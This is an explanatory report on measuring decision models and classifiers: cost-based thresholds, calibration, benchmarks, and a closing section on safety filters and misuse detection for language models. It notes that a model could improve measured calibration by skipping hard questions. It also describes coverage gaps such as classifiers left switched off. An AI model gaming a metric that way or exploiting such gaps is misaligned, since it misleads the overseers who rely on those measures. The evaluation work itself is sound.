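For priority, the penalty is 2 for each level too low and 1 for each level too high. The program should therefore move a ticket up a level whenever the chance that it belongs higher exceeds one third. Jev often gave the right level the highest probability but put more than a third of the probability on higher levels, so the program moved tickets that were already correct. These moves doubled the penalty. The increase is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the small number of templates.

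In the phishing test, a missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms, so the program flags any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave almost every legitimate email a higher probability than that, so the program flagged 498 of the 500 emails. It missed no attacks but raised false alarms on 241 of the 243 legitimate emails. Jev's top answers raised no false alarms but missed eight attacks, which is equivalent to 160 false alarms. The difference between 160 and 241 could be due to chance, and in a larger run the difference came from a single email template.

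Using Kev-9B's probabilities cut the cost of phishing decisions by 90%, but the remaining cost is exactly that of flagging every email, so the reduction is not a strong argument for using them. The other two Kev models and Laya's typed-decisions version also only matched the cost of flagging every email.

Kev-0.8B's top answers on anger were about 99% correct. If missing an angry customer counts as six times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any customer whose probability of being angry is above 1/7. Applying that threshold to the model's probabilities produces exactly the same total loss as flagging everyone. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the classifier was nearly perfect, even though in use it would flag every customer.

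Sharma and colleagues also found that a cascade can cost more than the share of escalated answers suggests. When Laya's English version passed the least confident 34% of its phishing answers to Jev, accuracy rose from 71% to 86%, compared with 80% when the same share was escalated at random. But each email came with eight questions and had at least one uncertain answer, so the operator would have to call Jev for every email. Even a call with one question costs 41% as much as a call with all eight.

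### Tuning a threshold on 100 cases

An operator with labelled cases can use them to choose the threshold instead of calculating it from the costs. Saha and Husain tried this with 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had marked whether each log contained a failure, and six decision models estimated the probability that it did. The researchers compared the default threshold of 0.50 with thresholds tuned for F1.

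To be used as an automatic alarm, a model also had to reach at least 80% precision and 80% recall. A model that flags every log can't meet the precision requirement unless at least 80% of the logs contain failures. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions could meet both requirements. Tuning helped Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash more, so a comparison of improvements alone would have favoured them, even though neither could meet both requirements.

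With only 100 logs, these results are rough. Even if half the logs contained failures, a measured recall of 80% would be compatible with a true recall from about 67% to 89%. The three models that passed might not all pass on another sample. The recommended procedure chooses the threshold on four fifths of the logs and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been used for testing. This avoids the overestimate that comes from testing a threshold on the same logs used to choose it, but the results are still imprecise because the sample is small.

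A threshold tuned on one question may also be useless for another. When Sharma and colleagues applied a threshold fitted on the anger question to the phishing question, Jev lost no accuracy, but Kev-0.8B lost 24 points and the typed-decisions version of Laya lost 23.

### Accuracy, calibration and speed in a broader test

TypedBench uses artificial cases with exact answers. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead converted 36 existing datasets into 11,257 questions in English and Chinese, covering ten areas from medicine to personal preferences. People had checked the reference answers. The study compares 25 configurations, of which 16 are decision models and the rest are general language models with or without written reasoning. Accuracy covers the 10,938 questions that don't ask for a rating. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 25 configurations.

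| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, no reasoning | 80.9% (1) | 0.116 (15) | 0.297 (3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 80.4% (2) | 0.078 (9) | 0.316 (5) |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% (6) | 0.015 (1) | 0.279 (1) |
| Jev | 78.4% (7) | 0.053 (6) | 0.287 (2) |
| Intern-Decision-2B | 55.7% (19) | 0.021 (3) | 0.553 (18) |
| Kev-0.8B | 49.6% (20) | 0.043 (5) | 0.617 (19) |

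The most accurate model ranks only 15th on calibration, and Kev-0.8B is better calibrated than Jev even though it gets half the questions wrong. Both small models rank near the bottom on the Brier score, which is computed over all options. Unusable responses count as errors for accuracy but are excluded from ECE and the Brier score, so a model could improve its measured calibration by failing to answer hard questions.

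The speed ranking depends on input length. For inputs up to about 1,000 tokens, every decision model that Duan and colleagues ran on their own hardware was faster than Jev. Their 4-billion-parameter model took less than 0.1 seconds and the 27-billion one about 0.2. The 27-billion models became slower than Jev at around 2,000 tokens and needed several seconds for the longest inputs, while Jev stayed below one second throughout. Only Jev's times include network delay, so its computation is faster than these figures suggest.

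Overall accuracy also hides differences between subjects. Two 27-billion-parameter decision models were the best of the 25 configurations on long documents, but in medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best language model.

Duan and colleagues then tested probabilities on problems with exact answers that can be calculated. In 100 of them, the chance of each of four outcomes follows from stated counts. Jev picked the most likely outcome every time. That outcome's true probability averaged 36%, but Jev gave it 89%. Jev would score 100% for accuracy here, but its probabilities would badly mislead a program that relied on them.

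This seems to contradict TypedBench, which mostly found Jev underconfident. The difference probably lies in the questions. On questions that Jev nearly always gets right, any confidence below 100% counts as underconfidence. On these tests, Jev's confidence falls too little when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Sharma and colleagues deleted the type of account from some tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well, and Jev still gave one of them 89%. When they removed the correct department from the options without offering "none of the above", its average confidence was again 89%. Jev can still rank errors well, and on every ticket and phishing question it did so at least as well as the other decision models in TypedBench. The evidence therefore supports Almeida's weaker claim better than the claim that the probabilities are calibrated.

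Duan and colleagues also let Jev choose each next action for an agent in τ-bench, the customer service test, while a language model filled in the details and wrote the replies. The median time per task fell from 267 to 161 seconds compared with the language model alone. But the share of successful tasks fell from 77.6% to 66.1%, and the 95th-percentile time rose from 696 to 816 seconds. Some wrong choices led to repeated lookups and retries. The drop in success was just as large in the shop tasks, where an idle agent passes few, as in the airline tasks, where it can pass many. Each task ran only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

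Duan and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, SII-Decision-27B, simulated about 330,000 voters in a US presidential election and predicted the winner correctly in 47 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.). In all four contests it got wrong, it predicted a Harris win and Trump won, and this shared direction mattered more than the number of errors. The model called one more contest correctly than an earlier simulation with a language model, but its errors in vote share were about twice as large, so counting correct winners alone would have made it look like the better simulation.

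One part of the study compares models' descriptions of social media users' interests with descriptions by another model, Qwen3-Max. Jev's descriptions agreed with this reference less than Qwen3.8-27B's did. But Qwen3.8-27B comes from the same family as Qwen3-Max, so it may have an advantage from producing similar output. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat any of the outputs as ground truth.

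### Hidden questions and new domains

SII-Decision-27B is Duan and colleagues' own model, and anyone can download their questions. Since October 20, 2026, the Hugging Face leaderboard of decision models has based its ranking solely on hidden questions. New questions of familiar kinds make up 60% of the score, and domains absent from the public tests make up the other 40%. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report results for their own model and its competitors, all scored by the people who run the leaderboard. The public scores below are calculated from the published differences.

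| Model | Public score | Hidden score | Familiar kinds | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammoth-1 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| Jeffan-31B | 73.1 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| GLiDE V1.2 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| d3-turbo v1.1 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 62.2 |

On the public questions, mammoth-1 would rank first of these six models, but on the hidden ones it is third and GLiDE is first. Hidden scores were about four points lower than public ones across all 225 models, so part of mammoth-1's 6.9-point drop may only mean that the hidden questions are harder. All six models score higher in new domains than on familiar kinds of question, so the new-domain questions must be easier, and the scores are useful only for comparing models. Jev trails GLiDE by 9 points on familiar kinds of question and by 14 in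 new domains.

Allahyar and colleagues also show why an overall calibration error needs to be broken down by type of question. GLiDE's was 2.0%, the lowest of the ten highest-ranked models, but it ranged from 1.8% on language questions to 7.5% on knowledge questions. On the same leaderboard, Jev 1.14's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 7.3 points, another sign that results on one set of questions don't carry over to the next, though Jev's version had also changed since TypedBench. Customers of a hosted model can't see such changes directly, so Sharma and colleagues ran the same 200 test cases on Jev at the start of each session and compared the answers with the previous ones.

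### Filters for requests to language models

Developers of language models use filters to find harmful requests and conversations. A filter that flags everything catches all harm, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless traffic. The false alarm rate also means little by itself, because a filter that flags nothing never bothers a legitimate user.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation in essence asks whether the model did the right thing for a given input. It also mentions people who mean no harm but ask about something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. Including their requests alongside ordinary ones makes it possible to count both mistaken refusals and unsafe answers, because it can be wrong either to refuse the dose question or to answer it carelessly.

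Detection rates do not count the legitimate requests that a filter blocks, and a filter made this error when Sharma and colleagues checked the labels in TypedBench. They asked the language model Claude Fable 5.1 to check their labels for 150 texts written as requests to an AI assistant. The provider's content filter blocked 40 of the texts because they contained harmful requests or attempts to manipulate a model, although the researchers only wanted them classified. The check was therefore least complete for the texts that matter most to a safety filter. Claude agreed with 320 of the 330 labels on the other 110 texts, and the ten disagreements came from three templates whose rule left the answer open.

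These filters may also score higher when the test data resemble their training data. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fomin, which found that the usual tests of filters for malicious prompts overstate AUC by 8 to 16 points compared with tests on a dataset left out of training.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for an Anthropic detection method in which Claude judges each conversation immediately after replying. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and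 needs only a short instruction and a brief answer.

Flagging a random 1% of conversations would catch only about 1% of the harmful ones, so this method does use the content. About 90% of its flags would be correct if 10% of conversations were harmful, but only about 7% would be if 0.1% were. The lower figure may be acceptable when a flag leads to a review, but would be a serious problem if each flag blocked a user.

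The 78% measures agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong. If the stronger classifier misses a harmful conversation, Claude's flagging it counts as a false positive, and Claude's missing it too doesn't count as an error. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so some of its apparent errors may be correct. To check, people would have to review a random sample of conversations, including some that neither model flagged.

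A detection rate also applies only when the filter is switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. For those exchanges, the safeguard was a constant classifier that let everything through, whatever its test results. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests it screens, but screens only 80% of them, catches 72% overall. An operator therefore needs to measure how much of the traffic reaches the filter as well as how well the filter classifies it.
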